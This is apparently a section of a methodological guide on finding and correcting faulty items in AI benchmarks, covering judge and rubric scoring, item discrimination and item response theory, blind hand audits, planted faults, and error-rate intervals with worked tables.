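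When Zhao and Li counted an average score of 3 or more as correct, the models recognised only 50–71% of the answers labelled correct in the dataset. The threshold probably explains much of this, because correct answers received average scores of about 2.9 to 3.2. A builder should choose the threshold using labelled responses, and shouldn't assume that a consistent judge is accurate.

The rubric may also be wrong or incomplete, which a better judge can't fix. Gupta and Joshi therefore recommend measuring the judge's errors separately from the rubric's. One way is to have experts grade some responses with the rubric and others without it. If the grades they give without the rubric differ from those they give with it, the rubric needs repair.

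### Choosing a scorer or changing the item

| Scorer | Typical false rejections | Typical false acceptances | Best suited to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | Other notation, extra words | Few | Option letters, whole numbers |
| Symbolic or numeric comparison | Notation the program can't read, missing units | Answers within too wide a tolerance | Numbers and formulas |
| Judge | Equivalent answers it can't verify | Partly correct, hedged or empty responses | Names and short descriptions |
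| Rubric | Good responses the rubric didn't foresee | Responses that mention the right points but connect them wrongly | Essays and long reports |

Changing the item is often easier than improving the scorer. One Omni-MATH problem asks for all pairs of positive whole numbers *m* and *n* for which *mn* − 1 divides *m*² + *n*². The key lists only four pairs, but there are infinitely many, and GPT-5 described them correctly with a formula. The scorer, GPT-5 mini, rejected this answer because its instructions were to trust the key. A builder could instead ask how many such ordered pairs have both numbers at most 100. The answer is 12, which can be scored by exact match. But a solver could find it by using a program to try every pair, so the new item doesn't require a general solution.

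Calculation items often need only a more precise question to be scored correctly. The *Beam Model Technical Report* notes that an answer can depend on how many digits a model uses for a physical constant. For example, an object that falls for 10 seconds covers 490 metres if gravity is 9.8 m/s² and 490.5 metres if it is 9.81. The question should state the constant, the unit and the number of digits. *MedPhysBench* (2026), a test of medical physics calculations, scores answers without a judge by converting units and accepting only a single value within a set range, so a response that lists alternatives fails.

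A builder should simplify an item this way if the final value shows the ability the item is meant to test. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* warns that allowing only answers a program can compare narrows the range of possible problems. If a test is meant to measure whether a model can write a proof, asking for a number instead makes scoring easier but changes what the test measures.

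## Finding faulty items from the pattern of results

Once many models have taken a test, its builder can look for faulty items using only a table of which models got which items right. An item is suspicious if its results don't fit the rest of the test, for example if the best models fail it and weaker ones pass.

### Difficulty and discrimination

An item's difficulty is the share of models that answer it correctly, so a higher figure means an easier item. Its discrimination is the correlation between success on the item and the score on the rest of the test. The rest score leaves out the item itself, because every item correlates perfectly with itself. Suppose six models take a test that includes these three items:

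| Model | Score on the rest | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | Right | Right | Wrong |
| B | 80% | Right | Right | Wrong |
| C | 70% | Right | Wrong | Wrong |
| D | 60% | Right | Wrong | Right |
| E | 50% | Wrong | Wrong | Right |
| F | 40% | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| **Difficulty** | | 67% | 33% | 33% |
| **Discrimination** | | 0.83 | 0.83 | −0.41 |

Items 2 and 3 are equally difficult, but only the best models pass item 2, as expected of a hard question. Item 3 could be Nadia's question with the wrong key of 5.50. Models A, B and C answer 7, and the scorer marks them wrong. Models D and E count only one notebook, as the generator did, so they match the key.

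The negative discrimination points to a wrong key because better models should be more likely to answer correctly, but it doesn't prove it. The item may have misled the strong models into a mistake that weaker ones avoided by luck, or the scorer may have rejected the strong models' correct answers because of their notation. With only six models, the pattern could also be due to chance. If two of the six passed an item at random, its discrimination would be −0.41 or lower 27% of the time.

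Real tests contain such items too. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) calculated these figures for 66 models on 567 MMLU questions. One question had a discrimination of 0.84. Others had values near or below zero, and on those questions some models that did well on the rest of the test did worse.

An item's discrimination also depends on its format. In *EduArt* (2026), a test of art history, one type of multiple-choice item averaged 0.61 and true/false items averaged only 0.25, probably because a guess at a true/false item is right half the time. A builder should therefore compare items with others of the same format.

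### Item response theory

Item response theory, which comes from educational testing, describes each item by a curve that shows how the chance of success changes with ability. A common version of the formula is

*P* = *c* + (*d* − *c*) / (1 + *e*^(−*a*(*θ* − *b*))).

*P* is the probability that a model with ability *θ* gets the item right. The difficulty *b* is the ability at which the curve is halfway up, and the discrimination *a* sets how steeply it rises there. The floor *c* is the chance of success for a very weak model, and the ceiling *d* is the chance for an arbitrarily strong one. A program estimates all these from the table of results by finding the values that make the results most likely.

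For a sound question with four options, *c* might be 0.25 and *d* might be 1. If *a* is 2 and *b* is 0, a model with an ability of −1 has a 34% chance of success, a model at 0 has 63%, and a model at 1 has 91%. If the key is wrong, even the best models rarely match it, so the estimated ceiling, *d*, will usually be low.

### Three signals on nine benchmarks

Truong and colleagues start from the common practice of summarising a model by its total score. If that score holds all the information the test gives about a model's ability, a single ability must underlie all the results, and a simple version of the formula applies, with *a* = 1, *c* = 0 and *d* = 1. A model that passes one item is then more likely to pass any other, so no two items should be negatively correlated.

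Three signals calculated from the pattern of right and wrong answers can help find faulty items. The first is an item's average tetrachoric correlation with the other items, which assumes that an answer is right when a hidden quantity reaches a threshold. The second, the scalability coefficient, adds up how strongly the item varies with all the others and compares the total with chance. The third is the correlation between success on the item and the total score. An item with a low or negative value goes to a reviewer.

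The researchers applied this to nine widely used benchmarks, each with published results from 40 to 91 models. They ranked each benchmark's items by tetrachoric correlation, and reviewers, including two medical professionals and a native Thai speaker, examined the 50 most suspicious. On the benchmark where the method worked best, 42 of the 50 items (84%) were faulty. Since this is the highest of nine results, precision on a typical test is likely to be lower.

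Some of the faults would be hard to spot in a quick read. In a Thai exam, image-to-text software had apparently misread the numeral seven as three, so the correct option was missing. One prompt in a safety test asked for a story about a scheming South Asian "bird", slang for a woman, to see whether models would write a negative stereotype. Models that wrote about actual birds scored better than models that interpreted the slang correctly.

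To save reviewers' time, Truong and colleagues also tried a judge that received the question, the key and several models' answers, then decided whether the item was valid and explained any fault. On the first 100 GSM8K questions, its precision was 98%. But 93% of the faults in this sample were scoring errors, such as rejecting 15.0 when the key is 15, which are easy to recognise once the judge sees the answers. The result is therefore weak evidence that a judge would be as good at finding wrong keys in difficult subjects.

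### An audit with 114 models

Land and Bikel used item response theory to look for wrong answer keys in seven benchmarks with 20,986 items. In four of the benchmarks, the task is to choose the best of several responses, many of which came from language models. The other three contain multiple-choice questions in mathematics and science.

They first estimated the ability of 114 models from items that behaved normally. They then fitted each item's curve twice, once with a ceiling of 1 and once with a ceiling of 0. A ceiling of 0 means that the chance of matching the key falls towards zero as ability rises. If the curve with a ceiling of 0 fitted the results better, they listed the item as suspect and ranked it by the size of the difference.

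Precision was 95% among the top 200 items, excluding those whose best answer is a matter of taste or convention. The method listed 874 items in all, and 81% of these had a wrong key or no clear best answer.

The labels behind these figures came from the model GPT-5.4, which first read other models' arguments for and against each key. The labels and the method could therefore share a bias towards the answers strong models tend to give. Land and Bikel also read the highest-ranked items themselves, except for the expert-written GPQA questions. They found that GPT-5.4 detected many faults correctly but sometimes supported the key when another answer was also acceptable.

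Many of the faults came from the way the items were made. To create hard comparisons, one benchmark pairs a very short correct response with a long response that contains a deliberate error. Some of the short responses no longer did the task. For example, one request was for a program that finds the elements two arrays share, and the supposedly better response only restated the request in a sentence.

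A builder may not need the full method, because ranking items by how many of the ten best models' answers differed from the key gave a precision of 91.5% in the top 200.

### Items that every model fails

An item's discrimination can't be calculated if every model fails it or every model passes it, because the results don't vary. In *EduArt*, every model passed 40 of the 871 items. Such items are usually harmless, but an item that every model fails needs a review.

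Land and Bikel found 27 items on which every model except the specialised reward models contradicted the key. They read all 27 and judged that 22 had wrong keys and five had no clear best answer, so none was simply hard. The 27 cases were not all independent, because four of the 22 items with wrong keys were variants of one mathematics problem.

The medical study *From Small to Large* audited all 107 questions that the twelve models missed and compared them with two other groups of questions. The auditor, a language model, wasn't told which group a question belonged to. The table's counts include only the faults that the second reviewer upheld.

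| Group | Questions | Faulted | Wrong or outdated key | Another answer equally good | Ambiguous or flawed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All twelve models failed | 107 | 65 (61%) | 19 | 22 | 24 |
| The four best models disagreed | 445 | 60 (13%) | 6 | 15 | 39 |
| All twelve models passed (sample) | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The auditor found faults far more often in questions that every model failed than in the others, but it called the key wrong or outdated in only 18% of the questions that every model failed. Most of the faults were ambiguous wording or more than one acceptable answer, which replacing the key would not fix. No clinician checked these verdicts.

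*Hard or Mislabeled?* has better evidence, because people had relabelled all 50,000 images in ImageNet's validation set. Overall, 11.1% of the original labels were wrong. Among the images that one older classifier got wrong, the share was 28%, and among the 1,892 that all 66 classifiers got wrong, it was 61%. Another 26% of these 1,892 had a correct label but showed several objects. Only 11% were what a builder would hope to find: correctly labelled pictures of a single object that no classifier recognised. (These shares leave out a few images whose relabelling was uncertain.)

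This selection effect probably damaged Humanity's Last Exam. In the ImageNet experiments, the error rate rose by a factor of about 1.4 each time the number of remaining images was halved. But ImageNet-A, a published set of images that a classifier had misclassified, shows that the effect can be avoided. Its builders had people choose clear pictures of single objects from the classifier's failures. A later check of 140 images found wrong labels in about 10%, no more than in ImageNet itself.

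Failure by every model is a much stronger sign of a faulty item than failure by one model. *KLEAR* (2026), a study of Korean-language tests, sorted 5,808 wrong responses by cause and attributed only 342 (6%) to defective questions.

### When the assumptions fail

These methods assume that one ability explains the results. Suppose a test has 90 algebra items and 10 law items, and the models that are best at law are weak at algebra. The law items would have negative discrimination even if they were all sound. A builder can reduce this problem by calculating the rest score within each subject.

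Subject labels don't always show which abilities matter, however. On MMLU-Pro, *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* found four main patterns in the results, which seemed to reflect kinds of reasoning more than subjects. The same analysis found a fault throughout a set of 1,000 deduction puzzles about which animals fear which. Models' results split the puzzles into three groups that matched their answers, such as "wolf" or "sheep", so scores depended partly on which animals the models tended to name. Looking for low discrimination could miss such a fault, because a model that gets one item right tends to get others with the same answer right too.

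The methods also need enough models, and the models have to differ. When Land and Bikel repeated their analysis with fewer models, the precision among the top 100 items fell:

| Number of models | Precision |
|---|---|
| 114 | 98% |
| 57 | 97% |
| 29 | 90% |
| 15 | 85% |
| 7 | 71% |

The smaller groups still covered the full range of ability, so seven models of similar strength would probably do worse. Truong and colleagues recommend 60 to 80 models from at least ten organisations, because similar models add little new information.

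The share of items flagged can depend more on the choice of models than on the quality of the test. Hu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Are Benchmarks Reliable?*, had six models answer each item 20 times, and flagged the item if weaker models beat stronger ones by more than chance would explain. They flagged 3.8% of GSM8K items with six models from one family, and 28.1% with six models from several families. On GPQA, they flagged between 48% and 58% with each of the three sets of models they tried. These are not error rates, since a reversal may only mean that a generally weaker model is better at one kind of question. Hu and colleagues traced one reversal to their own software, which had extracted a reference answer incorrectly.

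Shared mistakes can mislead the analysis in both directions. If strong models all choose the same attractive wrong option while weak models guess, a sound item appears to have a wrong key. Land and Bikel think this explains why their method flagged 6 of 165 GPQA questions. But they assumed that all the GPQA keys were right, so some of the six may really have wrong keys.

The opposite case, where a wrong key makes an item look excellent, is worse for generated tests. Suppose a generator leaves out a constant when calculating the key, and strong models make the same mistake while weak ones give all sorts of answers. The strong models then match the wrong key and the weak ones don't, so the item has high discrimination and no analysis of these results can reveal the fault.

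### What a precise list leaves out

A precision of 95% in the top 200 does not measure how many faulty items are further down, but Land and Bikel's figures allow a rough estimate. About 708 of the 874 items they flagged had a wrong key or no clear best answer, as did about 3% (roughly 550) of the 18,290 items they analysed but did not flag. The whole list therefore had a recall of only about 56%, and the top 200 could contain at most 16% of the faulty items.

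A short list limits recall even if every item on it is faulty. GSM8K has 88 known faults, so a reviewer who checks 50 items can find at most 57% of them. Truong and colleagues also combined their three signals. Requiring all three to flag an item found faults faster early in the review, but requiring only one found more in the end.

### Why a new generated test is a poor fit at first

A new test has no results to analyse. Collecting results from 80 models on 1,000 items takes 80,000 responses, and a builder who can run only five or six models will get a very unreliable ranking. Predicting the results from the text is a poor substitute. *LLMs Struggle to Measure What Distinguishes Students of Different Proficiency Levels* (2026) asked 42 models to estimate how well reading questions separate strong from weak human readers, and their direct estimates were unreliable.

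Faulty items are harder to find from the pattern of results when the test is very hard. If the best models solve only 2% of the items, nearly every item has the same result for all of them. In BenchBench, generators that had more items discarded tended to produce items with lower discrimination, but finding even this tendency required a panel of models.

Generated items also come in groups made from the same template. If 200 of 1,000 items share a template with a faulty answer program, models that make the same mistake as the program gain up to 200 marks. Their rest scores rise, and the faulty items appear consistent with the rest of the test. When calculating the rest score for an item, a builder should leave out all items from its template. The builder should also look at the average result for each template as well as for each item.

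The analysis becomes more useful as more models take the test, and Truong and colleagues suggest adding new models every three months. The analysis needs every model's result on every item, so the builder has to keep these as well as the total scores.

### Telling a hard item from a faulty one

The models' actual answers contain more information than the marks:

| Evidence | More typical of a hard item | More typical of a wrong key |
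|---|---|---|
| Success as ability rises | Rises, perhaps only among the best models | Falls |
| Best models' answers when marked wrong | Several different answers | The same answer |
| Repeated attempts by a strong model | Occasional success with sound reasoning | No success, or success only through a mistake |

These patterns are not conclusive. A trap question produces the same pattern as a wrong key, and an ambiguous question, like a hard one, can produce several different answers. If the best models agree on an answer that is equivalent to the key but written in different notation, the fault is in the scorer.

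A solution from a source other than the models is the best evidence that an item is hard but sound. *FuzzingBrain-Bench V1* (2026) asks models to find bugs in real software, and each of its 77 tasks contains at least one bug that has already been verified. In 13 tasks, no model found a bug. Without that verification, a benchmark builder might have deleted these tasks as impossible.

A test can still be hard after people check the items that most models fail and remove the faulty ones. *Hard or Mislabeled?* took 5,735 ImageNet images that at least 50 of 66 classifiers had misclassified. A separate group of 36 models got 22% of them right. Human reviewers agreed in two rounds of relabelling that 444 of the images showed only the object named in the label, and the same 36 models got only 44% of these right.

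## Auditing a sample by hand and deciding what to release

Some faulty items will pass every automatic check, and the checks can't show how many. To estimate the number, people have to examine a sample of the items that passed.

### Random samples and flagged samples

A random sample gives every remaining item the same chance of selection, so the share of faulty items in it estimates the share in the whole set. A flagged sample contains only items that some check marked as suspicious. Reviewing it finds more faults per hour, but its error rate applies only to flagged items.

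Most builders need both kinds of sample. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* used only a flagged sample, made up of every question that at least one model got wrong. It therefore treats its fault counts as lower bounds, since an ambiguous question goes unflagged if all the models read it as the answer key's author did.

Zhou, Colaco and colleagues (2026), in *SALUS*, used a random sample to audit BIRD, a human-written test in which models turn questions into database queries. They found that 68 of 200 reference queries were wrong. BIRD's builders had organised their own expert review and released a corrected version in November 2025, but 47 of the 68 errors were still in it. Because a sample drawn before a repair doesn't show what the repair achieved, a builder should draw the random sample last, from exactly the items to be released.

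### Blind solving and adjudication

As in the solvability check, the reviewer should get only what a test-taker gets and solve the item before seeing the key. After recording an answer, the reviewer sees the key and the scorer's verdicts on a few responses, then marks the item as sound or faulty.

If the reviewer's answer differs from the key, either could be wrong, so a second person has to decide. The builder should set the rule for resolving disagreements before the audit starts, to avoid the temptation to pick one that gives a lower error rate. For the dictionary-meaning test in *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026*, three lexicographers worked independently, and a label changed only if two of them agreed. This process changed 211 labels and removed 56 items that had no defensible answer. The lexicographers saw only items that a panel of models had flagged, so these counts don't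 show how many errors remain elsewhere in the test.

### Planting faults to test the reviewers

Reviewers miss faults too. *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials* describes an experiment in which a journal gave 607 peer reviewers three medical papers with nine major errors deliberately added. The reviewers found an average of 2.6 errors.

A builder can estimate what share of faults the reviewers catch by planting faults in sound items and mixing them into the sample. If the reviewers catch 21 of 30 planted faults, their estimated recall is 70%. The planted items don't count towards the error rate, and the builder must remove them before release. *To Err Is Human* (2025) tested an automatic checker of research papers in a similar way. People judged 316 of the checker's warnings to measure precision, and the researchers inserted 90 mistakes into 15 papers to measure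 recall.

The planted faults have to be as hard to spot as real ones. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) planted 100 errors in ten papers, but the first versions were so basic that the models found them all. Better ones often came from deleting text, such as the sentence explaining how a paper's main measure was calculated. The equivalent for a test item is to remove a number needed to solve it, such as the price of Nadia's notebooks. Faults found in earlier audits of the same generator are probably the best ones to copy, since a reviewer who catches arithmetic slips may still miss a misapplied theorem.

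The builder also needs to confirm that each planted fault appears in what the reviewer sees. *Auditing the Audit* (2026) reports a similar failure in its own software, which was meant to alter the formatting of test questions to see whether scores changed. On TruthfulQA, only 0.2% of the alterations left the prompt unchanged in an older version of the software, but all of them did in the version that produced the scores.

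### From a sample to an error rate

Even if a sample contains no errors, the rest of the test may. The usual upper bound is the error rate *u* at which a clean sample of *n* items would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

(1 − *u*)^*n* = 0.05.

Cheng and colleagues found no errors in 209 new same-computation items, so *u*, the 95% upper bound on the error rate, is 1.4%. When a sample of *n* items contains no errors, *u* is approximately 3/*n*. Islam and colleagues had 22 personal finance problems checked, also without finding an error, which gives a bound of about 13%. To claim an error rate below 1%, a builder needs 299 items in a row without an error.

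This calculation assumes that the items are independent. But Cheng and colleagues' 209 items came from 149 templates, and items from one template tend to be right or wrong together. Counting each template once raises the bound to 2.0%, which is the safer figure. A builder with 1,000 items from 50 templates should check at least one item from every template, because even if the check finds no faults, the upper bound on the share of faulty templates is still about 6%.

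When the sample does contain errors, the estimate needs an interval. Suppose reviewers find 16 faulty items among 200. The observed rate *p* is 8%, and the Wilson interval, a standard choice for proportions, is

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*),

where *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence. This gives 5.0% to 12.6%. The formula assumes that the test is much larger than the sample. If the 200 items come from a test of about 900, the interval is roughly 12% narrower. To halve its width, the builder needs about four times as many items.

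### Correcting for the reviewers' own mistakes

The 8% is the share of items that the reviewers called faulty, which isn't necessarily the share that are. If the reviewers have recall *r* and wrongly fault a share *f* of the sound items, a true error rate *π* produces an observed rate of *rπ* + *f*(1 − *π*). Solving for *π* gives

*π* = (*p* − *f*) / (*r* − *f*).

Statisticians call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for LLM judges. With a recall of 70% and false alarms on 1% of sound items, 16 faults in 200 give a corrected fault rate of (0.08 − 0.01)/(0.70 − 0.01), or 10.1%. The interval becomes 5.8% to 16.8%.

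Even this interval is too narrow, because the recall is also an estimate. Catching 21 of 30 planted faults is compatible with a recall between 52% and 83%, and that range alone would move the corrected rate from about 14% to 8.5%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives an interval that accounts for this uncertainty. It also gives a way to divide the calibration work between faulty and sound items.

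*Hard or Mislabeled?* shows how much the correction can matter. One person labelled a sample of ImageNet-Hard pictures without seeing the published labels, and the result implied that 41% of those labels were wrong. Correcting for errors that this person had missed raised the estimate to 57%.

The denominator *r* − *f* is the Youden index from the section on scorers. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when this index is small. A reviewer with 30% recall and 10% false alarms has an index of 0.2, so every extra percentage point in the observed rate adds five points to the corrected rate. It's better to find a more reliable reviewer than to correct the results of one this unreliable.

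The correction also cannot help when a reviewer of unknown recall reports no faults. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge that found nothing wrong in a batch of customer conversations, although it recognised only about a fifth of the kinds of error that people had identified. The paper concludes that without independent human data, a judge's reported rate of 0% puts no limit on the true rate. Planted faults can supply a limit by measuring the reviewer's recall. Cheng and colleagues' auditors found no faults in a sample of 209, which bounds the error rate at 1.4% if they caught every fault. The bound would be 2.0% if they caught only 70% of faults, and about 7% if they caught 20%.

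### How raters can agree on 97.3% of items and have a low alpha

The two people who rated BenchBench's generated items agreed on whether an item had a fatal flaw in 97.3% of cases. Yet Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement like Cohen's kappa, was only 0.32. The figures that Zheng and colleagues report are enough to reconstruct the table behind it:

| | Rater 2: flaw | Rater 2: no flaw |
|---|---|---|
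| **Rater 1: flaw** | 1 | 4 in these two cells together |
| **Rater 1: no flaw** | (see above) | 141 |

The raters disagreed on 4 of 146 items, or 2.7%. Between them they gave 292 ratings, of which 6 were "flaw" and 286 "no flaw". If someone shuffled these ratings and paired them at random, the two in a pair would differ 2 × 6 × 286/(292 × 291) = 4.0% of the time. Alpha is 1 minus the observed disagreement divided by this chance disagreement:

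1 − 2.74/4.04 = 0.32.

Flaws were so rare that two people assigning the same number of flags at random would have agreed on 96% of the items. The 97.3% agreement therefore mostly reflects the large number of items that no rater flagged. Among the flagged items, the raters found the same flaw in one and disagreed on four.

But the low alpha is weak evidence that the raters were unreliable, because it depends on so few items. If one rater had changed a single "no flaw" to "flaw" on a disputed item, alpha would have been 0.56. If one had instead withdrawn the flag on the item they both rejected, alpha would have been slightly below zero. A builder should publish the counts as well as alpha.

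The raters also scored ambiguity, solvability, format and the answer key from 1 to 5. Alpha for these scores ranged from −0.88 to 0.02, so Zheng and colleagues used only the yes/no judgment for their error rate. A yes/no question about a specific fault is probably better for most audits.

The overlap between two reviewers' findings also gives a rough estimate of how many faults both missed. Suppose one reviewer finds 12 faults in a sample and another finds 10. If 8 of these are the same, the estimated total is 12 × 10/8 = 15. The reviewers have found 14 between them, so they have missed about 1. If only 4 are the same, the estimated total is 30 and they have found 18, so they have missed about 12. Biologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to estimate animal populations. It assumes that the reviewers miss faults independently, so if they tend to overlook the same subtle faults,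 the estimate is too low.

### One pipeline from start to finish

Suppose a generator produces 1,000 candidates, 120 of them faulty. The builder's first check catches 40% of the faulty items and wrongly flags 5% of the sound ones. That 40% is about the share of MMLU's wrong keys that a unanimous vote of twelve models caught. The check removes 48 faulty items and 44 sound ones. Of the 908 left, 72 are faulty, or 7.9%.

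In general, the error rate after a check is *πc*/*f*, where *π* is the original error rate, *c* is the share of faulty items that pass and *f* now stands for the share of all items that pass. Here it is 0.12 × 0.60/0.908. *Hard or Mislabeled?* uses the same formula for filters that keep only images that models get wrong.

The builder then adds a second check that catches 50% of all faults and wrongly flags 5% of sound items. Its benefit depends on how many of the 72 faults missed by the first check it catches. If the two checks' misses are independent, it catches half of them, or 36. If the checks tend to miss the same faults, it may catch the 48 that the first check found and only 12 new ones. Its recall on the original candidates is 60/120, or 50%, in both cases.

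| Stage | Faulty | Sound | Total | Share faulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 120 | 880 | 1,000 | 12.0% |
| After the first check | 72 | 836 | 908 | 7.9% |
| After a second check, independent misses | 36 | 794 | 830 | 4.3% |
| After a second check, shared misses | 60 | 794 | 854 | 7.0% |

If both checks tend to miss the same faults, the second check removes 42 sound items along with 12 faulty ones. The builder can measure this overlap in advance by running both checks on 100 planted faults. The first check will miss about 60, and the second should catch about 30 of those if the misses are independent but only about 10 if they are shared.

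Checks that use different evidence are more likely to miss different faults. Zhou and colleagues compared the results of models' queries with the reference, and also compared the queries' structure. They looked for mismatches with the question's wording too, such as a "how many" question whose query doesn't count anything. Signals from different groups of checks had an average correlation of only 0.08. This could mean that some signals are mostly noise, but leaving out a group lowered the system's F1 score by up to 0.04, so at least some of them added information.

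Finally, the builder audits 200 random items from the remainder. The reviewers have a recall of 70%, and adjudication has removed their false alarms. These are the results to expect in the two cases:

| | Independent misses | Shared misses |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty items in the sample | 9 | 14 |
| Faulty items the reviewers find | 6 | 10 |
| Observed error rate | 3.0% | 5.0% |
| Corrected error rate | 4.3% | 7.1% |
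| 95% interval, treating recall as known | 2.0–9.1% | 3.9–12.8% |

The corrected rates are close to the true ones, but the intervals overlap so much that this audit couldn't show which case the builder is in. The audit would still take 80 hours at Islam and colleagues' pace of 24 minutes per problem. Reviewing all 854 items in the second case would take about 340 hours, and reviewers with 70% recall would miss about 18 of the 60 faults.

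### Repairing, dropping or releasing with a stated error rate

If the question is clear and only the key or scorer is wrong, the builder should repair the item. If nobody can tell what the question was meant to ask, dropping the item is usually better. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* followed this rule for 15 mostly human-written tests. Of 300 sampled GSM8K questions, it corrected the key for one and dropped 26. Of 250 sampled questions from the reading test SQuAD 2.0, it corrected 4 and dropped 86. Losing a third of a test can change what the test measures, so the builder should compare the test's topics and difficulty before and after dropping items.

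Repairing an item can also add faults. *AI-Enabled Quality Assurance for Multiple-Choice Assessment Items* (2026) discusses an experiment in which Balepur and colleagues had three models revise TruthfulQA items. The share of items that broke two or more writing rules fell from 97% to 64–68%, but the automatic check found new violations in 56–68% of the revised items. Since many of these rules concern style, the share with serious new faults is probably much lower.

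Repairing only the items that models failed biases the scores upwards. Suppose a test has 1,000 items, of which 950 are sound and 50 have a wrong answer key. A model answers 90% of the sound items correctly. On 30 of the other items, it answers correctly but is marked wrong, and on the remaining 20, it gives the same wrong answer as the key and is marked right. Repairing only the failed items raises its score from 87.5% to 90.5%, whereas correcting all 50 keys would give 88.5%.

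| Version of the test | Marks | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 855 + 0 + 20 | 87.5% |
| Only the failed items repaired | 855 + 30 + 20 | 90.5% |
| All faulty items repaired | 855 + 30 + 0 | 88.5% |

The original score was one point too low, and the partial repair makes it two points too high. Medical statisticians have the same problem when they compare a new diagnostic test with an imperfect older one and retest only the patients on whom the two disagree. The review *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology* says this is typically not recommended because the estimates are biased. A test builder can reduce the bias by also reviewing a random sample of the items that the models passed. If that sample contains many faults, the builder has to review the rest too.

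Releasing a test with known flaws is reasonable if they are small compared with the differences the test is meant to measure. BIRD's flaws are too large by this standard. Zhou and colleagues estimate that 37% of its reference queries are wrong, and calculate that the test can't reliably separate two systems less than 5.09 points apart, while the leading systems are only 1 to 3 points apart. It's best to set an acceptable upper limit before the audit. If the limit is 10%, the pipeline with shared misses isn't ready, because its interval reaches 12.8%.

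A stated error rate can also be far too low. ImageNet-Hard's builders removed 2,280 images with debatable labels and estimated that 14.7% of the remaining labels were still wrong. *Hard or Mislabeled?* reports that people who later relabelled the images found no correct label for 32% of those from ImageNet. The two figures cover different sets of images and may use different standards. Readers can judge such differences only if builders publish their method with the error rate.

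### What to publish with the test

A release should give enough detail for someone else to repeat the audit. For the pipeline with shared misses, the report might include:

| What to report | Example |
|---|---|
| Sources searched | Three public benchmarks and one web snapshot, with dates, search method, threshold and the number of matches at each level of similarity |
| Checks and their recall | The first check caught 40 of 100 planted faults, and the second caught 10 of the 60 that the first had missed |
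| Sample design | 200 items drawn at random from the final 854, solved blind, with a second reviewer for disputes; the reviewers caught 21 of 30 planted faults |
| Remaining error rate | 7.1% after correction, with a 95% interval of 3.9–12.8% before allowing for uncertainty in the reviewers' recall |
| Version history | Every item added, changed or removed, with the date and reason |
| Corrections | An address for reports, the name of whoever decides, and a list of open cases |

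Individual decisions are worth publishing too. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* releases each lexicographer's choice and reasoning, so a reader who disagrees with a label can see whether the lexicographers did too. In VeRA, each template's record includes its version, its audit results and the information needed to draw the same items again. If someone reports a wrong key, the builder can trace it to the template and find every other item with the same fault.

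The list of known problems should include the unfixed ones. *Auditing the Audit* marks each problem in its software as fixed or unfixed and lists three that remain. If a builder leaves a disputed item in the test, listing it lets readers recalculate the scores without it.

Corrections will continue after release, as they did for FrontierMath, whose builders raised their estimate of its error rate from about 5% to 42%. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) reports that an automatic auditor found 12 defects in ScienceAgentBench, a set of research tasks that people had already reviewed. The benchmark's builders confirmed the defects, some of which had made tasks impossible to solve.

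Every published score should include the test version, because scores from different versions aren't directly comparable. If a correction changes only keys or scorers, the builder can rescore the saved responses, but if it changes a question, the models have to answer that question again. If the test items are secret, people need a private way to report errors, because a public report of a wrong key would leak the question and its answer.
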